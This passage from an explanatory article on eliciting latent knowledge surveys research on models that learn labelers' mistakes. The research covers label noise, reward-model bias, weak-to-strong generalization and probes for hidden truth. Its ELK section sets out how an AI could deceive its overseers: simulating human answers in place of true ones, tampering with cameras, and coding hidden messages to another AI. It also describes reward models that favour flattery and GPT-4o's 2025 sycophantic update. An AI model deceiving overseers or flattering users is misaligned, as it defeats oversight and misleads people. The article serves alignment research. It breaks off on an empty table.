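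The breaker answers with a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It would then answer "yes" before the theft. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without producing a wrong answer, the penalty can favor it.

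The report also considers penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator would pass this test because it is specific to one predictor's internal language, while the ordinary simulator needs only the footage and would fail. But a simulator could include a check that recognizes the intended predictor, and give nonsense answers when paired with any other. If the predictor has a short description, like the rules of the Game of Life, the check adds little to the simulator's length.

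### Comparing answers to different questions

All of these methods judge answers one at a time. People could also look for patterns across many cases, as we did when we compared Clara's column sums with her marbles.

Suppose the AI has a 1 percent chance of stopping a thief and a 1 percent chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only appears safe. An innocent-looking action, such as reading the same place in the computer's memory repeatedly, raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent. The predictor represents this connection, but people don't know about it. After this action, the diamond appears safe about half the time.

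A person who sees the diamond apparently safe will think tampering and a successful defense equally likely, since both are equally rare in her experience. Over many such cases, a simulator reports tampering about 25 percent of the time and a successful defense about 25 percent of the time, but almost never both. If the two reports were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6 percent of cases. The translator reports tampering 49 percent of the time and a successful defense 1 percent of the time, and its two reports are unrelated. The pattern in the simulator's answers comes from human guesswork, so a penalty on such patterns would favor the translator.

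A reporter could get around this by simulating human answers and adjusting them until the suspicious patterns disappeared. To adjust them in the right direction, it would have to detect where people's expectations are wrong. This might take a lot of computation if it had to consult the whole predictor, but a model only twice the size of a person's model might be enough to find many of those errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the person's model, adjusting the answers could still take less computation than translating.

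Christiano and colleagues say their argument here is far from watertight. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because if consistency were enough to determine the truth, we wouldn't need to prefer simple explanations. Whether cheating is easier than honesty depends on the checks, and they think it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large advantage.

### How different an AI's concepts would be

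Several of these counterexamples depend on the translator taking more bits or more computing time than the simulator. People disagree about how likely this is in a real AI, mainly because they disagree about how closely its concepts would match ours. Wentworth expects an AI to arrive at many of the concepts people use, since those concepts are useful for predicting the world. Translation would then be fairly short. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky calls the thinking of such systems utterly alien, which would make translation long or perhaps impossible.

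Christiano and colleagues are between these positions. Researchers recognize some of the computations inside a large language model and fail to recognize many others. The models may use mostly human concepts that nobody has identified yet, or some of their computations may have no short explanation. The authors concede that their example with molecules, atoms and fields isn't very realistic, and that the physical world has only finite complexity, so the translator can't grow forever. They worry more about messy differences that don't fit a hierarchy.

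The simulator's length isn't fixed, because once people have AI assistants to help them label, a successful simulator has to imitate people together with their assistants. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the simulator as imitating the limit of a process in which AI repeatedly helps people train better AI. Such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to favor it, or it might give the right answer to every question. The organization says that showing either would require a new argument.

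But a predictor of people's behavior already contains a model of them, and a simulator may be able to reuse it. This would make the simulator simpler to describe, just as the labeler in the strawberry example became simpler to describe once the AI understood people. Christiano and his co-authors prefer to assume that the simulator builds its own model of a person. They think this version of the problem is harder, because preventing the reporter from reusing the predictor's model wouldn't stop it from simulating people by itself.

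These considerations favor different sides, and nobody has measured the length of either program for a capable AI. We can therefore conclude from the complexity argument that a preference for simplicity could select the simulator, but not that it would. In 2021 Christiano estimated that there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that ELK can be solved even in the worst case.

### The prize proposals and later work

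In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, totaling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome all the counterexamples listed so far, so the breaker needed a new one to defeat it.

Several contestants wanted to reward reporters whose answers change when the world changes. If the footage is the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, only the translator gives different answers in the two cases. But a reporter could also vary its answers without telling the truth, by using the predictor's internal state to choose randomly among the stories that a person would find compatible with the footage.

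Another common proposal was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers wouldn't help, but a reporter could use its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, as a code for passing information to the other AI.

Sam Marks proposed requiring answers to change gradually. For example, in a series of thefts, the thief might put up a fake picture in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". But it is hard to define when two situations differ only slightly. If the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes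 its internal state but greatly changes what that state represents, so the translator's answers would jump too.

Other contestants suggested starting with a simple predictor, for which the translator is the shortest reporter, and then improving the predictor in small steps. At each step, updating the translator might take fewer bits than replacing it with a simulator. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that begins to use an entirely new method of prediction alongside the old one. The translator then needs a whole new set of translation rules, and adding a simulator for the new method may take fewer bits than adding those rules.

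The contest also drew proposals to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolate to one who makes no mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies this idea to language models. During training, the model receives information about the quality of the oversight, and in use it has to answer as if an ideal evaluator were overseeing it. The paper cites earlier findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that track truth without using labels. If so, the model may already have the relevant knowledge, and training has to bring it out.

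The Alignment Research Center had two objections to such extrapolation. The model might learn to imitate an evaluator who is more careful than any in the training data but still fallible. Or it might learn how the labels depend on the evaluator's stated quality, and then behave badly when given a quality level that no real evaluator had. Like the other counterexamples, these are possibilities, and the method could still work well on actual models.

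*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They also want its best guess about whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't mention. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so their feedback can't reflect it directly. If they judge the AI's answers by what they would infer from the measurements, an AI that says what they would infer would earn the same feedback as one that gives its own best guess.

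In the weather example, the developers could put a light sensor on the roof and train the AI on the sensor's readings. The vault's owners can add more cameras, but the AI they want to question chooses plans based on what the cameras will show. A plan that fools both the old and new cameras would still look good to the owners.

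## Networks trained on people's labeling errors

The AI that guards the vault is hypothetical, but researchers have trained many neural networks on records that contain wrong labels. Training adjusts a network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that bring its predictions closer to the labels. It doesn't measure how many bits each possible explanation of the labels would take, so only experiments can show whether a network will reproduce a wrong label or treat it as an exception.

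### Random labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, with 50,000 training images in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned to reproduce all of them. It classified about 10 percent of new images correctly, the same as guessing, compared with 86 percent when it was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, another network reproduced 95 percent of about a million random labels.

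Under MDL, random labels would yield no concept, only a list of about 166,000 bits. The network has room for the whole list and stores it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this contradicts the idea that networks do well on new data because they can learn only simple rules, since such networks would fail to fit random labels.

Networks trained on labeling errors may still learn simple rules first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) measured how complicated a network's rule was by counting the images whose predicted class would change if their pixels changed very slightly. Networks trained on random data had many more such images than networks trained on real data. The researchers also trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real labels,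 the network got many of the same images right every time, presumably because simple patterns covered them. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize individual labels. If so, stopping training early could let a network learn the pattern without memorizing the mistakes.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labeled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labeled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were then correct, while random labeling alone would get about 10 right. The best network still recognized 91 percent of new digits. The number of correct labels needed for 90 percent accuracy rose with the share of random ones, from about 2,000 with 10 random labels for each correct one to 10,000 with 50.

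Random labels that favored one wrong digit did little harm until that digit was nearly as common a label as the correct one, which agrees with the theorems about idealized labelers. But the errors in this experiment depended only on which digit an image showed, not on how it looked, whereas people are more likely to misread a badly written 7 than a clear one.

### Networks that learn wrong sums

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, a record much like Anna's exercise book. Five percent of the additions had random wrong answers, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the 2,000 wrongly answered sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end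 of training, it reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers and still did well on new sums.

Du and colleagues read off the digit that each layer of the model favored. For about half of the sums that the model had learned to answer wrongly, one of the later layers still favored the correct digit, and the final layer then replaced it with the memorized one. This resembles a two-part code, because the model works out what the rule implies and then changes the answer for the exceptions. But the model has no separate list of exceptions, since the same parts of it do the adding and hold the memorized answers.

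Networks don't always learn the rule first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition that wraps around to 0 at 113, as a clock does at 12. Early in training, the networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones, and the same happened with handwritten digits. Liu and Lu used the whole training set at every step, while most training uses small batches, which may explain why their results differ from older ones. Even so, early stopping is less dependable than the older results suggested.

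When 80 percent of the training answers were wrong, Liu and Lu's networks also got many new sums wrong, but the researchers could extract nearly perfect addition from them. Each unit's parameters rise and fall in waves as the numbers run from 0 to 112. Keeping only the strongest wave in each unit preserved the rule and removed most of the memorized mistakes. The researchers looked for waves because mathematicians had already described how a similar network can add. A method that didn't use this knowledge recovered less, so the rule was in the network but hard to separate from the mistakes without already knowing a good deal about addition.

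Language models show some of the same behavior. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a fine-tuned model went through a fitting phase and a settling phase before it memorized wrong labels. It also cites evidence that adjusting only a small part of a model makes it more resistant to wrong labels. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that language models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in worked solutions, but even a few errors that spoil every later step do considerable harm.

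### Mislabeled test images

Researchers usually judge a network by its answers on a separate test set, whose labels may also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used test sets. For every item, they had a classifier that hadn't trained on that item estimate the probability of each class. They used these probabilities to estimate how often labelers confused each pair of classes, such as tigers and cheetahs, and so how many labels were probably wrong. They then flagged that many items, choosing those where the classifier most clearly favored another label. Five people reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the largest sets, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

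"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of test labels across ten datasets were wrong, and nearly 6 percent in ImageNet. The study used a classifier to flag labels that didn't fit a pattern found in the others, which roughly tests the idea that the simplest fit captures the concept rather than the labelers' mistakes. On average, people confirmed 51 percent of the flagged errors. The method misses any mistakes that the classifier has learned to make.

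In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) later trained seven people to relabel all 50,000 of ImageNet's test images from scratch, with suggestions from AI models. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong. One photograph, which the researchers traced to a biologist in Utah, was labeled "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost identical to anyone but an expert.

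Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the original and corrected labels. The overall ranking hardly changed, but it nearly reversed on the 1,428 ImageNet images where people had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. None of the networks had trained on these images, so they couldn't have memorized the wrong labels. The larger ones seem to have learned which mistakes the labelers tended to make.

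Northcutt and colleagues mention another possible cause: researchers had chosen the designs of newer networks based on scores on the original labels. The choice of images may also have mattered. The team had used ResNet-50, a relative of ResNet-18, to pick out the suspicious images and propose the alternative labels, so similar networks probably had an advantage.

In Volkov and colleagues' results, four networks trained on ImageNet's labels scored between 88 and 91 percent against the corrected labels on all images with a valid label, while three general models that handle both text and images scored between 75 and 78. But on images that each had a single correct class but were originally mislabeled, the general models scored about 46 percent and the ImageNet networks 36 or 37. This suggests that the networks learned some of the labelers' mistakes from ImageNet's labels, although the suggestions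 shown to the annotators may have biased some corrections in favor of the general models. The best ImageNet network did about as badly on these images as the other three, so the comparison doesn't confirm that small networks do better.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the corrected labels to check how often a label is wrong when networks don't predict it. For 1,892 test images, none of 66 networks trained on ImageNet predicted the given label. Among those images with a clear verdict, 61 percent of the labels were wrong, compared with 11.1 percent overall.

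By the same figures, however, these images include only about a fifth of the wrong labels. For each of the rest, at least one network predicted the wrong label without having seen the image. With 66 networks, some of these matches must be luck, but in many cases the network has probably learned the labelers' habit. Anyone who treated only the labels that every network rejected as mistakes would count most of the mistakes as part of the concept.

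Newer tests also contain many errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research group Epoch AI that found errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes 63 percent of the error cases its experts audited to faults in the tests. When a test is faulty, a model can lose marks for a correct answer. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) suggests checking whether models have memorized published labels by correcting the labels and seeing whether scores fall on the corrected items. But this would detect only memorized labels, so a model that had learned the labelers' habits could pass.

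### Learning who wrote the question

A network can also use differences between labelers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested BERT, a 2018 language model, on three sets of language problems written by paid workers. When they told the model who had written each problem, its accuracy rose from 52 to 56 percent on a set of science questions and by 1.6 points on the largest set. It rose by a similar amount on the third set, but that gain could have been luck. In two of the sets, BERT could also recognize the most productive writers from the text alone.

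BERT was often less accurate on questions by writers whose work it had not been trained on. The science questions were written by 84 people, one of whom wrote about a quarter of them. Geva and colleagues held back all the questions by five of the less productive writers, trained BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy on the held-back questions with its accuracy on a random selection of the same size. They did this for five such groups, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for every group. On the other two datasets, it was lower for only about half of the groups.

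To check whether the new writers' questions were just harder, the researchers held back the questions of one productive writer at a time, then moved up to 30 percent of them into the training set. BERT's accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so unfamiliar writing habits caused much of the difficulty. In the largest dataset, with 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, accuracy changed only slightly.

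The experiment shows that a network can use information about the labeler to predict labels, and can work out some of that information for itself. It doesn't show BERT learning anyone's mistakes, because the workers wrote the text as well as the answers, and every answer may have been correct. In the strawberry example, an AI needed a model of human judgment to predict the button, whereas BERT only needed to pick up on a few people's ways of writing.

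### Human errors and random errors at the same rate

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared people's labeling mistakes with artificial ones. They paid people to relabel CIFAR-10's training images, three people per image, and about 18 percent of the labels were wrong. They then made artificial sets of labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. If people had labeled a quarter of the trucks as automobiles, the researchers would also mislabel a quarter of them, but choose which ones at random.

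| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority of three people | 9% | 88% | 92% |
| A wrong label wherever anyone gave one | 40% | 78% | 87% |

People's mistakes in the majority's labels lowered the network's accuracy by about 5 points, while artificial mistakes at the same rate lowered it by less than one. People tend to mislabel images that look misleading, so a network can learn to label trucks that look a certain way as "automobiles".

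The labels themselves show this clustering. If mistakes had been spread evenly across the images, 44 percent of images would have had at least one wrong label from the three people. The actual figure was 40 percent, because people tended to mislabel the same images. For about 240 images, all three people gave the same wrong label, so a majority vote doesn't correct it. But with 100 classes instead of ten, the gap between human and artificial errors was only about one point, and some training methods designed for wrong labels nearly removed it even with ten.

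In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) got what looks like the opposite result. They searched the web for pictures of each class, had people identify the wrong ones, and replaced part of a clean training set with those. Networks trained from scratch to recognize 196 car models averaged 78 percent accuracy across ten error rates with the web errors, and 54 percent with random errors. Accuracy also fell much less late in training with the web errors. This suggests the networks may not have learned the pattern before the mistakes, in which case stopping early would help little.

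The two results are compatible if the effect of wrong labels depends on whether they conflict with correct ones. In Wei and colleagues' record, a misleading picture of a truck is labeled "automobile" instead of "truck", which moves the boundary between those two classes. Many of the wrong web pictures belonged to none of the classes in the test. A picture of some other car among the examples of a particular model makes that class less consistent but doesn't take an example away from any other class in the test. Similarly, Rolnick and colleagues found that adding randomly labeled pictures from a different collection did only about half as much damage as mislabeled pictures from the original one. The error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a network will learn from the errors.

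### Longer and more agreeable answers

To train chatbots, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Each choice is a label. A reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and usually predicts that people will choose answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A's score is one point higher than the other answer's, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions match people's choices. Anything about an answer that helps predict the choice can affect its score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

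Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 60 percent of the time and the better one 75 percent of the time. Recording a choice takes one bit with no rule, about 0.97 bits with the rule "longer wins", and about 0.81 bits with a rule for quality. If the length rule takes 20 bits to state, using it shortens the total description after about 700 comparisons. If the quality rule takes 10,000 bits, the length rule gives the shorter total until about 62,500 comparisons. A learner that prefers short descriptions could therefore start with the length rule even though quality predicts the choices better.

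A reward model might favor long answers for two reasons. People may choose on quality, and the model may use length as a simple stand-in because better answers are often longer. Or people may favor length itself, so a model that predicts their choices has to favor it too. More comparisons should reduce the model's reliance on length in the first case but not in the second. A quicker test is to change an answer's length without changing its quality and see whether people and the model both change their choices.

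In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated a single one of five features: length, heavy formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60 percent of pairs, and their choices differed from people's in about 40 percent. On average, the correlation between a feature and a strong reward model's choices was about 0.36, compared with about −0.12 for people's choices. The models had evidently learned to reward features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

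This supports the idea of a simple stand-in, but it doesn't rule out the training labels as a cause. The researchers traced the problem partly to patterns in the training data, and further training on contrasting pairs reduced the disagreement with people from about 39 to 33 percent. The averages may also hide differences between features. In the earlier *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. At least part of the bias toward agreement therefore seems to come from the people who supply the labels.

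OpenAI's experience in 2025 supports the same conclusion. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it.

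OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed. But if users gave higher ratings to agreeable answers, agreement itself predicted the labels, and more ratings of the same kind would have reinforced the model's tendency to agree. Whether those ratings were mistakes depends on what users meant by them. Someone who pressed thumbs-up to say "I enjoyed this" may have been correct, and the error was in treating the rating as "this is a good answer". To find out, researchers could show users what a flattering answer had left out or got wrong, and ask whether they wanted to withdraw the rating.

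## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones

Many of the networks that learned people's labeling errors had learned nothing about the subject beforehand. A large language model trains on an enormous amount of text before anyone gives it labels for a task. It may already represent the concept its labelers intend, in which case the labels only have to identify that concept. Some wrong labels might then do little harm, and the model could become more accurate than its labelers, as Simon came to sign more accurately than the parents he learned from.

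It is hard to test this with people as the labelers, because the task would have to be one where the model can outdo them and the researchers still know the answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in place of people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, meaning that they gave an already trained model some further training on one task. This *weak supervisor* then labeled new examples, making mistakes as it went. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the *student*, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is

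(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct labels. In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labeled ImageNet photographs with 56.6 percent accuracy. A student trained on its labels reached 60.7 percent, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 63.7 percent. The student therefore recovered 4.1 points out of 7.1, or about 58 percent of the gap. A larger student reached 64.2 percent, but with correct labels it could have reached 74.9, so it recovered only 42 percent. (The "correct" labels were ImageNet's own, some of which are wrong.)

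### Language tasks, chess and people's preferences

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was originally trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often more than 50% for the largest students | rewarding confident answers |
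| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, and almost never above 20% | first training the student on the text of the answers, without the ratings |

Plain training penalizes the student only for disagreeing with its supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues added a term, the *confidence loss*, that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The added term made results slightly worse for smaller students, presumably because their answers were less reliable.

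In the preference task, the correct answer is whichever answer people chose. A student that recovered the whole gap would predict those choices as well as it could, including any made because an answer was long or flattering. So this task can show whether a student overcomes a small model's errors, but not whether it overcomes people's errors.

### How much the students copied

If a supervisor labels 70 percent of cases correctly, a student that agrees with it on 80 percent must have repeated its mistakes on at least 10 percent of cases. Burns and colleagues found that students trained simply to match the labels often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they were copying some of the errors.

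The copying got worse as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks and 5 more on preferences, but finding that moment requires correct labels. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student given 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly and stayed about as accurate as its supervisor. With 2,000 labels it surpassed the supervisor, and with 20,000 it surpassed it early but then became less accurate as training continued.

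Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. With the confidence loss, a few students' answers matched the truth more often than they matched the training labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors are hard for a larger model to fit, at least from limited data.

They then varied the kind of error while keeping the number of errors the same. In one experiment, the supervisor and the student were both simple classifiers of science questions, and their inputs were numbers that a language model had computed for each question. The supervisor used only some of these numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student trained on the supervisor's labels was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced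 the supervisor's mistakes with random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

Finally, they took a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers and flipped some of its labels at random. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It apparently removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the simplest fit would.

In another test, they made the supervisor's labels trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the label as somebody's opinion. Plain training then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 percent before, and the confidence loss recovered about 5 percent instead of 80. MDL would also favor copying. If the supervisor gets 3,000 of 10,000 labels wrong, listing its mistakes takes about 8,800 bits, while "repeat the opinion in the question" takes perhaps 20 bits and leaves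 no exceptions.

Burns and colleagues say a main reason for caution about their results is that future models may imitate people's errors much more easily than the students imitated small models' errors. The students had never trained to predict what small models would say, but future models will have learned to predict people from vast amounts of human writing. A second caveat is that the students' original training text probably included questions like those in the tests, with good answers. Knowledge that a future model works out for itself, and that nobody has written down, may be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment avoids this second problem because its students had learned from images without any labels.

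### Mistakes the student has trouble fitting

The theorem that the truth is the best predictor of a radiologist's labels assumes that she is more likely right than wrong on every X-ray. A supervisor model usually gives the same answer each time it sees the same input, so if that answer is wrong, repeated labeling won't correct it. If the student has unlimited labels and can choose any hypothesis, the best predictor of those labels is a copy of the supervisor. The student can therefore correct the supervisor's mistakes only if something limits what it learns.

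Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute a strong model's ability to correct its supervisor's mistakes to the correctly labeled cases near the mislabeled ones. Suppose the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review "positive" if it contains "incredible" and "negative" if it contains "horrible". It gets "an incredible waste of two hours" wrong and "a horrible waste of two hours" right. A student that only counts words can fit every label using those two words, and it repeats every mistake. A student that represents what the reviews mean will tend to treat these two alike. If it calls the first positive, it will probably call the second positive too, contradicting the second review's label. If each mislabeled review has three close neighbors with correct labels, a student that treats all four alike matches one label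 by copying the mistake and three by correcting it.

The proof requires the supervisor to be wrong about fewer than half of the cases in each class. It also requires that the mislabeled cases have enough correctly labeled neighbors and that the student usually gives neighbors the same answer. Distant raccoons could meet the first condition, since they are a small share of the things that aren't cats, and still fail the second. Their nearest neighbors are other distant raccoons, which the labeler also called "cat", so a student can call them all "cat" and still give neighbors the same answer. Lang and colleagues show how to check the neighbor condition on real data, and found some evidence that it holds, though in a limited set of tests.

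The other main account measures errors by their squares, as in curve-fitting. Suppose the student can express the true function, and that any average of two functions it can express is also one it can express. Then, if it finds the best fit to the supervisor's labels,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves this and calls the disagreement the *misfit*. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 5 and the student disagrees with it by 2 after training, the student's error is at most 3. If the student can fit the supervisor perfectly, the misfit is 0 and there is no improvement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. Real networks generally violate the assumption about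 averages, so the paper also proves a version for mixtures of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

The number of mistakes a supervisor makes therefore doesn't determine how good a supervisor it is. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, because the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. The paper also constructs two worlds that are identical in everything the learner can observe without correct labels, including the supervisors' labels and the students trained on them. Training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other. A limited number of correct labels can distinguish these worlds, but more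 unlabeled data can't, just as more of the radiologist's labels couldn't distinguish hers.

A supervisor's errors can also depend on how the data it labels differs from the data it learned from. A supervisor that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, prove for a simplified model that a student with enough labels always improves on such a supervisor if unusual cases, such as cows on sand, are equally common in both sets of data. As the two proportions move apart, the gain shrinks and may disappear. In their experiments, it helped to retrain the student on the cases it was most confident about. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) presents a framework in which training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the truth,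 however much data there is.

In the accounts based on neighbors and on misfit, the student corrects only the mistakes it has trouble fitting. Larger students had trouble fitting the errors of small models, which follow patterns that were of no use for predicting text. This finding is less reassuring when people supply the labels, because language models learn to predict text full of people's errors and may therefore fit those errors more easily.

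### Bob's wrong answers

Even if a model learns to repeat mistakes, it may still represent the truth internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically wrong when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob takes a region's most populous city for its capital. In arithmetic, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 68 + 57 = 225 true and 68 + 57 = 125 false.

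The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a network computes at one layer on the way to an answer. They trained each probe on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested it on the hardest quarter, with Bob's. A probe could fit the labels on Alice's questions by finding either what the model represented as true or what the model was about to answer. The two are the same for Alice but differ for Bob, so the test shows which one the probe had found. Alice's questions are like the cases people can check, where the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.

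The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50 percent. On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe scored 79 percent on average. A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 53 percent, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 87 percent on her hard ones. The best probes therefore recovered about three-quarters of the difference between those two scores. They recovered 89 percent when the questions were no harder than those in training. The results varied by subject, from 40 percent for science questions to 92 percent for deciding which hemisphere a city was in. In two of the sets, the models' behavior for Alice and for Bob differed too little to measure anything.

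Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. The final layer of the small model that memorized wrong sums behaved similarly. Mallen and colleagues chose which layer to probe using only Alice's easy questions, taking the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on them as at the best layer.

They also tried probes that used labels only to decide which of two directions meant "true". One method looks for a direction in the network's activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite, confident values. It recovered 54 percent of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions, even though being able to train on all of them is supposed to be the advantage of doing without labels.

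These results are encouraging about systematic error, since a probe trained without Bob's mistakes could often recover the correct answer where Bob was wrong. But the quirky models had also trained on correct answers for Alice, which encouraged them to keep representing the truth. If people made the same mistake in every label, training would not encourage this, and the model would represent the truth only because of what it had learned earlier. People's labels also don't include a name that signals when to expect mistakes.

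### Labels that a model gives itself

The probes still needed some correct labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed human labels altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that fit together according to the model itself. It gives a set of labels the score

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

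where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts from about eight random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the labels it ends up with.

The first part of the score is a form of simplicity, because a label that is probable given the others takes few bits to record for someone who has the same model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects the method to description length this way, with the pretrained model supplying the code. In effect, the method is the simplicity proposal without any record of people's usage to fit. It searches for the concept with the shortest description in the model's code, and relies on people meaning the same concept.

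Labeling every statement true would be simpler still, since each label would then be easy to predict from the rest. The second part of the score prevents this by counting contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to one problem correct. When the researchers removed this part from the score for the task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers, the search almost always gave every statement the same label.

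| Task | Labels for comparison | Accuracy after training on them | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
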